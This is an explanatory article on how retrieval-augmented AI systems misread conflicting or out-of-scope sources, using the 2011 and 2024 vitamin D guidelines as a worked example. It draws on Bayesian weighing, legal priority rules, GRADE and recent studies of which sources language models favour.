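# How AI systems handle conflicting sources and the limits of what their answers cover

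## What does an AI system do when it answers from several sources?

Many AI systems answer a question by finding relevant documents and writing one reply, usually with links. Web search engines put such replies above their results, chatbots produce them when they search, and lawyers, journalists and customer-service departments run similar systems over their own files. In the standard method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model, which is a program trained to predict text, writes the reply from the retrieved documents. The documents may disagree, differ in authority or leave the matter open, but the reply is a single smooth paragraph. A claim in the reply that the documents, taken together, do not support is a misreading.

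Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model stores a lot of factual knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can state facts from this model memory without consulting a document, but developers cannot easily update the memory, and nobody can look up where a given statement came from. Lewis and colleagues connected a model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, so that developers could replace outdated documents and readers could inspect the passages behind an answer.

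### Two guidelines for one question

Suppose a healthy 40-year-old in Prague asks a chatbot how much vitamin D to take each day. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem of conflicting sources with a similar question and simplified figures, in which a search finds one guideline for 400 international units (IU) a day and a later one for 600 to 800. The real guidelines are more complicated. The Endocrine Society, an international body of hormone specialists, has issued two on vitamin D that point this person to different doses.

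Holick, Binkley and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation, Treatment, and Prevention of Vitamin D Deficiency*, suggested that adults aged 19 to 50 need at least 600 IU of vitamin D a day, and that keeping the blood level above 30 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml) may take at least 1,500 to 2,000 IU. According to the Endocrine Society's *Vitamin D for the Prevention of Disease Guideline Resources* (2024), the panel for the newer guideline suggested that adults under 50 keep to 600 IU and take no supplement beyond it.

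| | 2011 guideline | 2024 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Patients at risk of deficiency | People with no established reason for vitamin D treatment or testing |
| Younger adults | At least 600 IU; perhaps 1,500–2,000 IU or more to keep the blood level above 30 ng/ml | 600 IU, no supplement beyond that |
| Adults of 75 and over | At least 800 IU, with the same note on blood level | A supplement beyond 800 IU; best dose unknown |
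| Blood level to aim for | Above 30 ng/ml | None |

Pilz, Pludowski and colleagues (2026), in *The 2024 Endocrine Society Guideline on Vitamin D*, point out that the Society no longer endorses the 30 ng/ml target, which was the reason for the larger dose in its superseded 2011 guideline. The Society's current advice for a healthy 40-year-old is 600 IU. The 2011 guideline is still useful for some patients. The 2024 panel left out people who absorb vitamin D poorly, for instance after a gastric bypass, and Holick has suggested that doctors keep to the 2011 recommendations for patients whom the new guideline does not cover.

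### From the question to the citation

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system cuts its documents into short pieces, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a guide for developers, describes chunks of up to a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Chunking separates sentences from the text around them. Anthropic's example is a line from a company filing, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which on its own doesn't identify the company or the quarter.

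Splitting the 2011 guideline into 100-word chunks causes the same problem. A section heading limits the guideline to patients at risk, but about a hundred words on infants and children separate that heading from the recommendation for adults. A chunk that contains the whole adult recommendation therefore cannot include the heading, and it gives a dose with no date, publisher or mention of risk.

The system typically writes its own search queries, which can omit details the user gave. "Vitamin D recommended daily dose adults" is a reasonable query, but it leaves out the user's location, Prague. Location matters here because, according to the review *Vitamin D*, Central European guidelines from 2023 favour blood tests and a level of 30 to 40 ng/ml, while the Endocrine Society now advises against routine testing.

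Retrieval compares the query with the chunks. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In Lewis and colleagues' system the probability of choosing chunk $z$ for question $x$ is

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{d}(z)$ is the chunk's vector and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ the question's. The system keeps only the few chunks with the highest scores. Many systems add a keyword search, which catches exact strings, such as an error code, that a search by meaning can miss. The formula has no term for who published a chunk, when, or whether the publisher has since withdrawn it. Those facts count only if the words of the chunk happen to carry them, so a passage on adult doses from 2011 and one from 2024 may well score about alike.

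Next the system ranks the candidates. Anthropic describes a second model that scores 150 chunks against the question and passes on the best 20. Ranking can also use source credibility and recency alongside relevance to the topic, according to *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025). If the system passes on only the text of the top-ranked chunks, the language model gets no record of why they ranked highest.

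Copies make sources harder to rank. A Charles University website hosts a copy of the 2011 guideline that somebody downloaded in January 2015, nine years before the guideline was replaced. A clinic's site hosts *Guideline Summary NGC-8727* (2016), which summarizes the same guideline and includes the line "This is the current release of the guideline." A system that dates pages by when they were uploaded can judge either one to be newer than it is. A system can also mistake the two for separate sources that agree.

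The chosen passages then go into the model's context, the text available to it as it writes. Lewis and colleagues joined the passage and question end to end. Wang and colleagues describe the conventional system as one that strings all the documents together and may never flag that two of them conflict. The combined text includes no title, date or publisher for a passage unless a developer attaches them. Legal or official status is especially hard to include because it is often stated in a different document. The Society's 2024 page has the words "updates and replaces" in an introductory line, well above the doses, and a text from 2011 could not contain them. Human readers also needed help with this, and the Society later published a correction stressing that the new guideline replaces the old one.

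Now the model writes the answer, token by token. In the simpler of Lewis and colleagues' two designs, the probability of an answer $y$ is a sum over the retrieved passages:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the model would write $y$ with passage $z$ in its context. Each passage is weighted by its retrieval score, so a passage counts for more when it closely matches the question, regardless of its authority. In the design Anthropic describes, all the passages go into one prompt, and the model's processing determines how much each one counts. In both designs, the model's memory also contributes and can supply words that no passage contains. For the Prague question, the result might be "Adults should take 600 to 2,000 IU a day." Each end of that range comes from a guideline, but neither panel recommended the range itself.

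Finally, the system adds citations, which are links attached to individual sentences or to the whole reply. A link gives a web address, but it does not show which edition of the document is there, who issued the document as opposed to hosting it, or which patients it covers.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three kinds of disagreement that can arise when an AI system answers from several sources, based on where the conflicting information is located.

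A context-memory conflict occurs when the text in the context contradicts model memory. A model whose training ended before June 2024 could have learned only the older vitamin D advice, but a search may bring up the new guideline. Xu and colleagues attribute these conflicts mainly to model memory going out of date or to somebody putting false material into the documents or the conversation. The context is more reliable in the first case and model memory in the second, so neither deserves trust by default.

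An inter-context conflict is a disagreement between documents, such as the two guidelines. The usual causes in the survey are outdated pages and misinformation, but competent people also disagree in good faith. In early 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, whose reference intakes the Endocrine Society still uses, issued its own report on vitamin D. *IOM committee members respond to Endocrine Society vitamin D guideline* (2012) says that the two reports had different purposes and that their disagreements had confused clinicians and the public. Small slips also cause conflicts. Pilz and colleagues give 800 IU as the reference intake from age 75, while the Society's page gives it for everyone over 70.

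The third kind, intra-memory conflict, is a conflict within the model's memory. It appears when a model gives different answers to the same question after the question is reworded. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) illustrates it with two training biographies of one person that differ only in the university. When asked to complete a sentence about where that person studied, the model has two competing continuations. Causes of intra-memory conflict include contradictory training texts, randomness in how a model picks its words, and side effects of attempts to edit single facts in its memory.

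Researchers still use the scheme, with additions for newer systems. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) treats conflict between a model's memory and an external tool's output as another type. For AI agents that keep both stored memories and written procedures, *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies a contradiction between the two as a special case of inter-context conflict.

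### Four conditions that produce misreadings

Locating a conflict does not explain why an answer is wrong, and some answers are wrong without any conflict. Four conditions are worth distinguishing because each calls for a different reply.

Some sources may have more authority than others to settle a question, either through expertise or through the power to make the rule. For example, a library's own notice and a business directory may disagree about whether the library opens on a public holiday. The library sets its hours and the directory only copies them, so the notice settles the question, and a reply that "hours may vary" leaves out the answer.

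In other cases nobody can settle the question yet, which is called indeterminacy. Suppose a daughter asks how much vitamin D her 80-year-old father should take. The 2024 panel favoured a supplement at that age but held that the best dose is unknown, and the trials behind its advice used 400 to 3,333 IU a day. Confidently giving her one figure would overstate what the experts know. Shao (2025) observes in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that AI tools often give answers on unsettled science anyway.

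An information gap is a missing fact that the answer needs. The gap can be in the question, as when a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent but does not name the country. If the system assumes a country without saying so, it may correctly state a rule that does not apply to the tenant. The gap can also be in the sources, when none of the pages the system consulted contains the needed fact.

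Finally, a claim may be true only within certain limits, such as a place, a date or a group of people. For example, a town's website might have the sentence "Parking in the centre is free" under the heading "Sundays". If an AI system copies the sentence word for word but leaves out the heading, a driver who relies on the answer could be fined for parking there on a Tuesday.

One answer can have several of these problems at once. The 1,500 to 2,000 IU figure has lost both its scope limit and its authority, and if the user never mentioned being healthy, the answer also has an information gap.

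### Misreading and fabrication

All of these errors can occur without fabrication, which is when a model produces a court case, quotation or study that does not exist. Writers often call both kinds of error "hallucination". Shao's definition, for example, covers both fabricated and inaccurate output.

After users posted strange replies from AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results, the company distinguished between making things up and misusing real sources. In its May 2024 post *AI Overviews*, Google said the feature generally does not make things up, and blamed most errors on a misread query, a missed nuance of language or a shortage of good pages. One user had asked how many rocks to eat. Hardly any serious page deals with that question, but a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on it, and the reply linked to that page. Other replies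 drew on forum jokes, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google had an interest in the milder explanation, and bad advice can still cause harm when its source is real. The distinction is still sound, because the pages existed and the error was to treat jokes as advice.

An AI system can also distort a source more subtly, by leaving out a few words. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines AI tools answering questions about a set of news and legal documents. In one reply, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. The senator, the hearing and the document were real, but the reply had dropped the words that marked the claim as one person's view. Some replies also contained invented quotations, so both faults can occur in the same system.

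A reader can catch an invented court case by searching for its name, but a misreading is harder to catch because the cited page exists and contains the figure. If the chatbot tells the 40-year-old in Prague to take 1,500 to 2,000 IU a day and links to the Charles University copy, that reader would have to notice the heading about patients at risk, see that the dose is meant to reach a target blood level, and then find the 2024 guideline, which the chatbot didn't cite.

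## How should conflicting sources be weighed?

For plain matters of fact, probability theory offers a standard. Suppose sources disagree about the year a company was founded. An official registry gives 1998, and such registries are right 95% of the time. Three blogs give 1996, and such blogs are right 70% of the time. Assume for now that one of the two years is correct and that both are equally likely before anyone consults the sources.

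Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same thing as a probability of 75%. For evidence $E$ the rule is

$$\frac{P(1998 \mid E)}{P(1996 \mid E)} = \frac{P(1998)}{P(1996)} \times \frac{P(E \mid 1998)}{P(E \mid 1996)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, here 1. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the true year is 1998 divided by its probability if the true year is 1996. The registry gives 1998 with probability 0.95 if that is the true year, and by mistake with probability 0.05 if the true year is 1996. Its entry therefore multiplies the odds on 1998 by 0.95/0.05 = 19. By the same reasoning, each blog multiplies them by 0.3/0.7 = 3/7.

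If the blogs are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely, their ratios multiply:

$$19 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^3 \approx 1.5$$

Odds of 1.5 to 1 give 1998 a probability of about 60%. If two of the bloggers copied the third, the three posts are one piece of evidence, so the factor 3/7 applies only once.

| Evidence for 1996 | Odds on 1998 | Probability of 1998 |
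|---|---|---|
| One blog, or three that share one origin | 8.1 to 1 | 89% |
| Three blogs, with an even chance that they share one origin | 6.0 to 1 | 86% |
| Three independent blogs | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Four independent blogs | 0.64 to 1 | 39% |

Repetition is evidence only to the extent that each writer could have come up with a different answer. A thousand reposts of one blog would therefore leave the probability at 89%, while a fourth independent source would be enough to outweigh the registry.

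Readers usually can't tell whether the blogs are independent. The second row of the table shows this case, and the result is much closer to the copied case than to the independent one. If 1998 is the true year, three independent blogs would all get it wrong only 2.7% of the time, while three posts with one origin would do so 30% of the time, so agreement on a mistake is a sign of copying.

The assumption that only two years are possible also matters. Suppose instead that eleven are possible and mistakes are spread evenly over the ten wrong ones. Three independent blogs would then rarely give the same wrong year, and the probability of 1998 drops to about 1.5%. If the blogs share one origin, it is still about 85%, so the result now depends almost entirely on where they got their date.

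Before counting sources, it helps to look for signs of a common origin, such as a shared misspelling or a link to the same page. The two web copies of the 2011 vitamin D guideline should count as one source. A model's memory may not be an independent source either, since the model could have learned 1996 from the same blogs during training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse language models' preference for a more credible one.

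The percentages are the weak point of the calculation. Reliability depends on the kind of question, and a registry that is excellent on registration dates may have no record of when the founders started trading. Nobody has measured reliability for most sources. The arithmetic still helps show which considerations matter and roughly how much.

### Expert authority and rule-making authority

The weighing changes if the question is when the company legally came into existence, in a country where the law makes the registry's entry the moment of creation. The entry then determines the date, rather than being 95% reliable evidence of it, so no number of blogs can outweigh it. Evidence still matters for judging whether the web page shows the entry correctly.

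Philosophers make the same distinction between theoretical (expert) authority and practical (rule-making) authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a doctor, whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, and a government, whose speed limit of 55 miles per hour imposes a duty to keep to it. Even if a traffic engineer proves that 65 would be safe, the limit remains 55 until the government changes it.

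Both kinds share what Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, calls content-independence, meaning that a statement's force comes from its source and doesn't depend on whether the listener finds the content convincing. Schauer's example is the exasperated parent who resorts to "Because I said so!" A reader who follows an argument and agrees with it isn't relying on authority, because the argument would be just as convincing from anyone else.

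The same source can have both kinds of authority, for different people. A federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the rulings of the Second Circuit, the appeals court for that region, even when the judge thinks them wrong. A judge in the Tenth Circuit, which covers a group of western states, is free to ignore them, but may choose to follow them in a securities case because the Second Circuit has more experience in the field. Schauer calls such an authority optional. An AI system describing a Second Circuit ruling should therefore tell a lawyer in New York that the ruling binds the court and a lawyer in Denver that it is respected advice. The system can't give each source a fixed authority score, because a source's authority depends on who is asking and where.

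The legal philosopher Joseph Raz went further than most in letting an expert's word displace other evidence. Raz's *The Problem of Authority* examines how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to somebody else's. According to McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, Raz's answer is that an authority is normally legitimate when people act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. The directive then replaces their reasons rather than being added to them. Raz extended this to experts, holding that people get no benefit from expert advice unless they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence. McMyler doubts that Raz's notion of pre-emption can carry over from action to belief.

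Much of the apparent disagreement between Raz and Bayes disappears once we consider whether the sources are independent. Bayes' rule discards no evidence, but it doesn't count the same evidence twice. If a panel of specialists has already taken a trial into account, a reader who accepts the panel's conclusion and then adds the trial as further support has counted the trial twice. The reader can still add evidence the panel didn't have, such as a trial published later or a fact about the particular patient. For a layperson, or a language model with six passages in its context, that usually means using the panel's judgment in place of the studies it reviewed.

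Schauer also observes that a lawyer who cites a case in "support" of a claim often shows only that some court has reached that conclusion before, even if more courts have reached the opposite one. He compares this to the humorist Dave Barry's line "I am not making this up." A link under an AI system's answer may likewise show only that some source agrees with it.

### When rules conflict

Rule-makers also contradict one another, and sometimes themselves. Lawyers have three traditional priority rules for this, as Relac (2025), in *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, explains:

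- A higher rule prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), as a constitution does over a statute.
- A later rule prevails over an earlier one (*lex posterior*).
- A specific rule prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*).

The second rule is the hardest to apply from search results. A legislature can repeal an old statute explicitly, or it can pass an incompatible new one and leave the courts to conclude that the old one has lapsed. When that happens, there may be no document marking the old statute as repealed for a system to find.

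The rules can also point in opposite directions. In 1934 the US Congress gave qualified Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and in 1972 it barred racial discrimination in most federal employment. Employees who were not Native American sued, and a three-judge court held that the later statute had implicitly repealed the earlier one. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that judgment in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), holding that the general ban did not cancel a specific rule for a specific situation. As evidence of what Congress had wanted, the justices also noted that it had created new preferences for Native Americans in teacher training soon after the 1972 act. The Court had already called it "familiar law" in *Bulova Watch Co. v. United States* (1961) that a specific statute controls a general one whichever came first. An AI system that always follows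 the newest statute would therefore get this case wrong, as the three-judge court did.

Relac gives the rules a rough order. A later but lower rule is generally thought never to override an earlier, higher one, while an earlier specific rule only sometimes overrides a later general one. Occasionally, rank, date and specificity all fail to settle a conflict. Relac imagines one rule that forbids drivers to stop in front of military bases and another that requires them to stop at red lights. If there is a red light in front of a base, neither rule is more specific, and if a single legislature passed both on the same day, neither is higher or later. The problem is worse between states because they have no common legislature. Koskenniemi's (2006) report for the UN's International Law Commission, *Fragmentation of international law*, examines the same three relations among international rules.

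The two vitamin D guidelines are somewhat like the 1934 and 1972 statutes, and Holick's advice to keep using the older guideline for patients the newer one leaves out resembles the rule that a specific statute prevails over a general one. But the Endocrine Society expressly replaced its 2011 guideline, and a guideline doesn't bind a doctor as a statute binds a court. So for a patient who has had a gastric bypass, the weight of the older advice depends on the evidence and expertise behind it.

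### Grading medical evidence

In medicine, guideline panels in many countries, including those of the Endocrine Society, judge evidence using a scheme called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel collects the studies that bear on one outcome, such as broken bones in people over 75, and rates its certainty about the combined result as high, moderate, low or very low.

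Randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, which follow people who made their own choices, start at low, because people who choose to take vitamins differ from other people in many ways. The panel then lowers the rating if it finds any of the following:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree without a good explanation
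- patients, treatments or outcomes unlike the ones in question
- too few data for a precise estimate
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished

Observational studies can sometimes earn a high certainty rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of producing it. For example, nobody has run a trial that assigned people to smoke for decades, but the effect of smoking on lung cancer is huge and increases with the number of cigarettes.

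Prestige is not on either list. A study gets no credit for coming from a famous journal or a large institution, and a small, unknown trial gets full credit if the researchers did it well. Disagreement among the studies does count, because it lowers the panel's certainty in the result. A reply that confidently reported only one of two conflicting trials would leave out the disagreement, which is a reason for less confidence.

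GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Panels usually write "we recommend" when nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, and "we suggest" when sensible patients could choose differently. The strength depends on benefits, harms, costs and what patients value, as well as on the evidence. Two panels can therefore agree about every trial and still give different advice, and rereading the trials would not settle which panel is right.

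GRADE ratings also depend on judgment, and a rating of "moderate" can't be used as a probability in Bayes' rule. But assessing a body of evidence with GRADE involves much the same questions as assessing the blogs in the company example: how often this kind of source is wrong, and whether the reader is seeing all the evidence or a selection.

### Matching the response to the conflict

All of this assumes that the sources answer the same question and that it has one answer, but often at least one of these assumptions is false. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted 458 questions by how the top search results for each disagreed, and assigned a suitable response to each type of disagreement.

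| Relation between the sources | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Some are outdated | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? (35, 37 or 38) | Give the most recent figure, perhaps mentioning the older ones as older |
| One is in error | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Give the correct date and ignore the wrong one |
| They differ in opinion or research findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Present the disagreement neutrally |
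| They give different answers that are all correct | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| They agree | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without hedging |

The *Prison Break* case shows why the type of conflict matters. Season 5 began on April 4, 2017 and ended on May 30, but one web page mistakenly gives May 30 as the release date. One poor reply in the paper stated that the season premiered on April 4 and that "the season was released on May 30". The reply contains the right answer and cites a real page for each sentence, but it presents both dates as correct, so the reader can't tell which is wrong. Giving both sources equal weight would be correct for the transport question.

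Cattan and colleagues distinguish disagreements from compatible answers by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once. Someone can believe that King Fahd airport in Saudi Arabia is the world's largest by area and that Atlanta's has the most passengers, so a question about the biggest airport has at least two good answers. Applying the test often requires the full documents. When the researchers searched for when Toyota "first came", the short extracts on the results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. In the full articles, these dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the first cars.

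The same could be true of the company with the registry entry. If its founders began trading in 1996 and registered the business in 1998, nobody made a mistake, and the 60% figure answers a badly posed question. The right reply gives both years and what happened in each. A system should therefore look for ambiguity before weighing the sources.

Outdated sources need similar care. A 2022 article that counted 32 countries with same-sex marriage is too old to establish today's total, but it may have been accurate when it was published, so its age is no reason to think less of its publisher.

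Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, sort conflicts into six types, three with one correct answer and three that call for a balanced summary. One type they add is a difference in granularity, as when one line of reasoning about a patient ends in a broad syndrome and another in the particular microbe behind it, and both diagnoses are right. Another is a conflict caused by faulty inference, where the sources start from the same symptoms but one makes a reasoning error that leads to a wrong diagnosis. Resolving that kind of conflict requires checking the reasoning, and the publisher's reputation is of little help.

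Yang and colleagues score the balanced summaries by how evenly a reply draws on the documents it was given. This is a fair measure if the documents have equal standing, which the researchers assume for these types. Outside such a test, if four of five articles rewrite the same press release, a reply could score well by drawing on all five equally, even though it would mostly repeat that release.

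The third row of the table has a related problem. Cattan and colleagues group conflicting research findings with conflicting opinions, and ask for a neutral summary in both cases. This works for their question about whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, but much less well for their question about whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. Trials of a painkiller can differ in quality, size and the kind of pain they treat, and a reply that presented them as two camps would leave out what GRADE is meant to assess. For research findings, a good reply reports the disagreement and how strong the evidence is on each side.

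Identifying the type of conflict is hard even for people. Cattan and colleagues had two annotators label each question separately and resolve their differences, and then a third reviewed the result. The best model they tested in 2025 chose the right label 65% of the time. Giving the models the correct label raised the share of suitable responses by 24 percentage points on average, but hardly changed how often the responses contained the correct answer.

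### Do rankings entrench mistakes?

One objection is that this approach favours established institutions. A system that ranks registries above blogs and medical societies above individual doctors will repeat the institutions' mistakes and discount the outsiders who notice them. The vitamin D case partly supports this objection. In 2011, a system that put the Endocrine Society first on all questions about hormones would have repeated the blood-level target that the Society later dropped.

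The worry about deferring to authority is older than AI. Schauer describes a long line of philosophers who think it irrational to act against one's own best judgment because an authority says so, as when a pedestrian waits at a "Don't Walk" sign on an empty road. By contrast, according to *Dethroning the Hierarchy of Authority*, an article in the *Oregon Law Review*, the legal profession sees legal analysis as illegitimate unless authority explicitly supports it.

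For factual questions, the best reply is that a source's weight, unlike a fixed rank, can change. The registry outweighs one blog because of its record, but if checks showed that it was right only 70% of the time, one blog would cancel it out. Even if it were right 95% of the time, four independent blogs that agreed with one another would outweigh it. Institutions also count as separate sources only if they judge the evidence independently. Ten health agencies that adopted one agency's advice without reviewing the evidence themselves count as one source. Schauer suspects that Justice Antonin Scalia and his allies on the US Supreme Court had a similar worry about foreign law, and saw the shared opinion of many nations as groupthink instead of many separate judgments.

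A rule is different, because it can be in force and still be bad. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give needs the notice period in the statute, even if a blogger argues well for a different period or the model rates another as fairer. The reply can include critics' view that the period is too short. Accepting a rule-maker's authority also does not mean treating it as absolute. Schauer's standard example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim although the wording of the wills statute allowed it.

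There is also an argument for following rules even where they give the wrong result. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship*, points out that people may have good reasons to disobey a law in a particular case while lawmakers have equally good reasons to require obedience, because people who decide for themselves also make mistakes. The developer of an AI system is in a similar position to the lawmaker. A model allowed to override official sources whenever it finds a blog more convincing will sometimes be right, but it will also accept some convincing false claims. Whether a strict ranking of sources does more good than harm then depends on how well the model judges the exceptions, which developers can test.

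The objection is strongest when one system answers millions of people, because a mistake in how it ranks sources reaches all of them. Readers who weigh sources for themselves make different mistakes, and some will notice what others missed. If bloggers repeat the system's answers, later searches will find posts that look like independent confirmation. A reply that gives 1998 but mentions that several blogs give 1996 at least gives readers something to check.

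## What do models do when their sources disagree?

A model that answers correctly may have relied on the better source, or it may have already learned the answer. To rule out prior learning, Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 conflicts about fictional people, buildings and companies. Each conflict consists of two small tables that differ in one fact, such as a woman's nationality. The sources are also fictional: a town's civil registry, a newspaper, a private person, or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers showed the tables to 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and asked a question with two possible answers, A and B.

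### Which sources count for more?

A model may lean towards one answer before it has any information about the sources. Schuster and colleagues therefore asked each question with and without source names, and took the difference in the probability of answer A:

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when the tables have no sources, and 70% when A comes from a registry and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over all the conflicts. They showed each pair of tables in both orders because the order also affects which answer a model favours.

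All 13 models tested gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Their combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above private people and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers let the models decline to answer.

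This is a reasonable default for a nationality or a date of birth, but it depends only on the type of source. A rule that newspapers outrank individuals would wrongly favor the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* over the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on atomic submarines. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found Oppenheimer the more credible of the two.

What a model says about which sources it trusts is an unreliable guide to its behaviour. The researchers asked models directly about their preferences, covering 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but stronger, while in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

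### Majority or mere repetition?

Schuster and colleagues then tested three setups in which social media users, who ranked low, outnumbered a government source. They measured how much each one changed the models' preference compared with when each side had one table.

| What supported the social media answer | Users | Copies of the table | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
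| One table credited to two users | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

By the Bayesian standard, a repeated table should count as new evidence only if it comes from a second independent user. The models did almost the reverse. All of them switched to the social media answer when its table was repeated, even when one user had supplied both copies, but they kept the government's answer when two users shared a single table. They also favored the repeated table when it had no source.

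In a search system, copied pages can therefore outweigh a better source. For example, the two web copies of the 2011 vitamin D guideline could together count for more than the single page that replaced it.

The researchers prompted the models to identify the sources behind each answer, judge their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This moved the models a little way back towards their original ranking, but in most cases did not restore it.

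Further training worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and kept one unchanged as the "teacher" while training the other, the "student". The training minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big)$$

Here $U$ is a prompt with one copy of each table, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the answer probabilities of the teacher and student, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's answers to $U$ close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer $R$ as the teacher answers $U$.

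The training examples involved only newspapers and private people, while the test used government and social media sources. Training combined with a prompt to consider credibility cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The student model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over no source.

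The remedy may have a drawback. After training, the model treated two users who each had a table more like two users sharing one, which is right only if one user copied the other. Schuster and colleagues note that in their simple setting, deleting duplicate tables would have worked as well. Copies on the web often differ in wording, and nobody has tested the trained model on such material.

The design is also limited because the models had to choose a letter immediately, without reasoning step by step or writing a reply. The results therefore show which source a model favours, but a model that favours the registry might still mention the other figure if it could write a paragraph.

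### The first passage gets most of the weight

Yang and colleagues had seven models write responses to 5,781 sets of conflicting passages, covering their six types of conflict. The types with one correct answer are temporal conflicts (each passage is true of a different date), misinformation (some passages are false) and inferential conflicts (one line of reasoning is faulty). The types that call for a balanced summary are ambiguity (different people or things share a name), perspective (opposing views) and granularity (different levels of detail). The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on the types with one correct answer.

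| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. One misinformation question shows why the task is hard. A genuine passage reports that metformin, a diabetes drug, speeds recovery from lung scarring in mice, but two invented passages in the same scientific style report the opposite, so a model that goes with the majority gets the answer wrong.

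For the summaries, Yang and colleagues measured how much each passage contributed. A small separate model read a set of passages $S$, and the researchers recorded $v(S)$, the average log-probability it gave to the words of the summary. A passage's contribution is the amount by which adding it raises $v$, averaged over the possible sets of other passages. With two passages, the contribution of the first is

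$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

This is a Shapley value, which economists use to divide the proceeds of joint work. In summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the total on ambiguity questions, 38.4% on granularity and 35.0% on perspective. If the model had used all the passages equally, those shares would have been roughly 34%, 19% and 22%. All seven models favoured the first passage, and it remained dominant after the researchers shuffled the order.

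Favoring the first passage may sometimes do no harm, because search systems usually put the most relevant passage first. But if a model relies mostly on that passage, its answer may reflect the most relevant source rather than the most authoritative one.

A reply can pass an ordinary accuracy check even if it draws unevenly on its sources. On perspective questions, the passages supported 92.5% of the claims in replies by GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. But the model used the passages unevenly, scoring 34.5 on a scale where 0 means equal use and 100 means use of only one passage.

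An older study, *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found a bias in the other direction. The researchers gave 12 models one passage that matched their memory and one that contradicted it, then asked a multiple-choice question. When the contradicting passage came last, Llama 2 7B kept to its memory 56.44% of the time, while Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, did so only 38.97% of the time. Su and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to favour later evidence.

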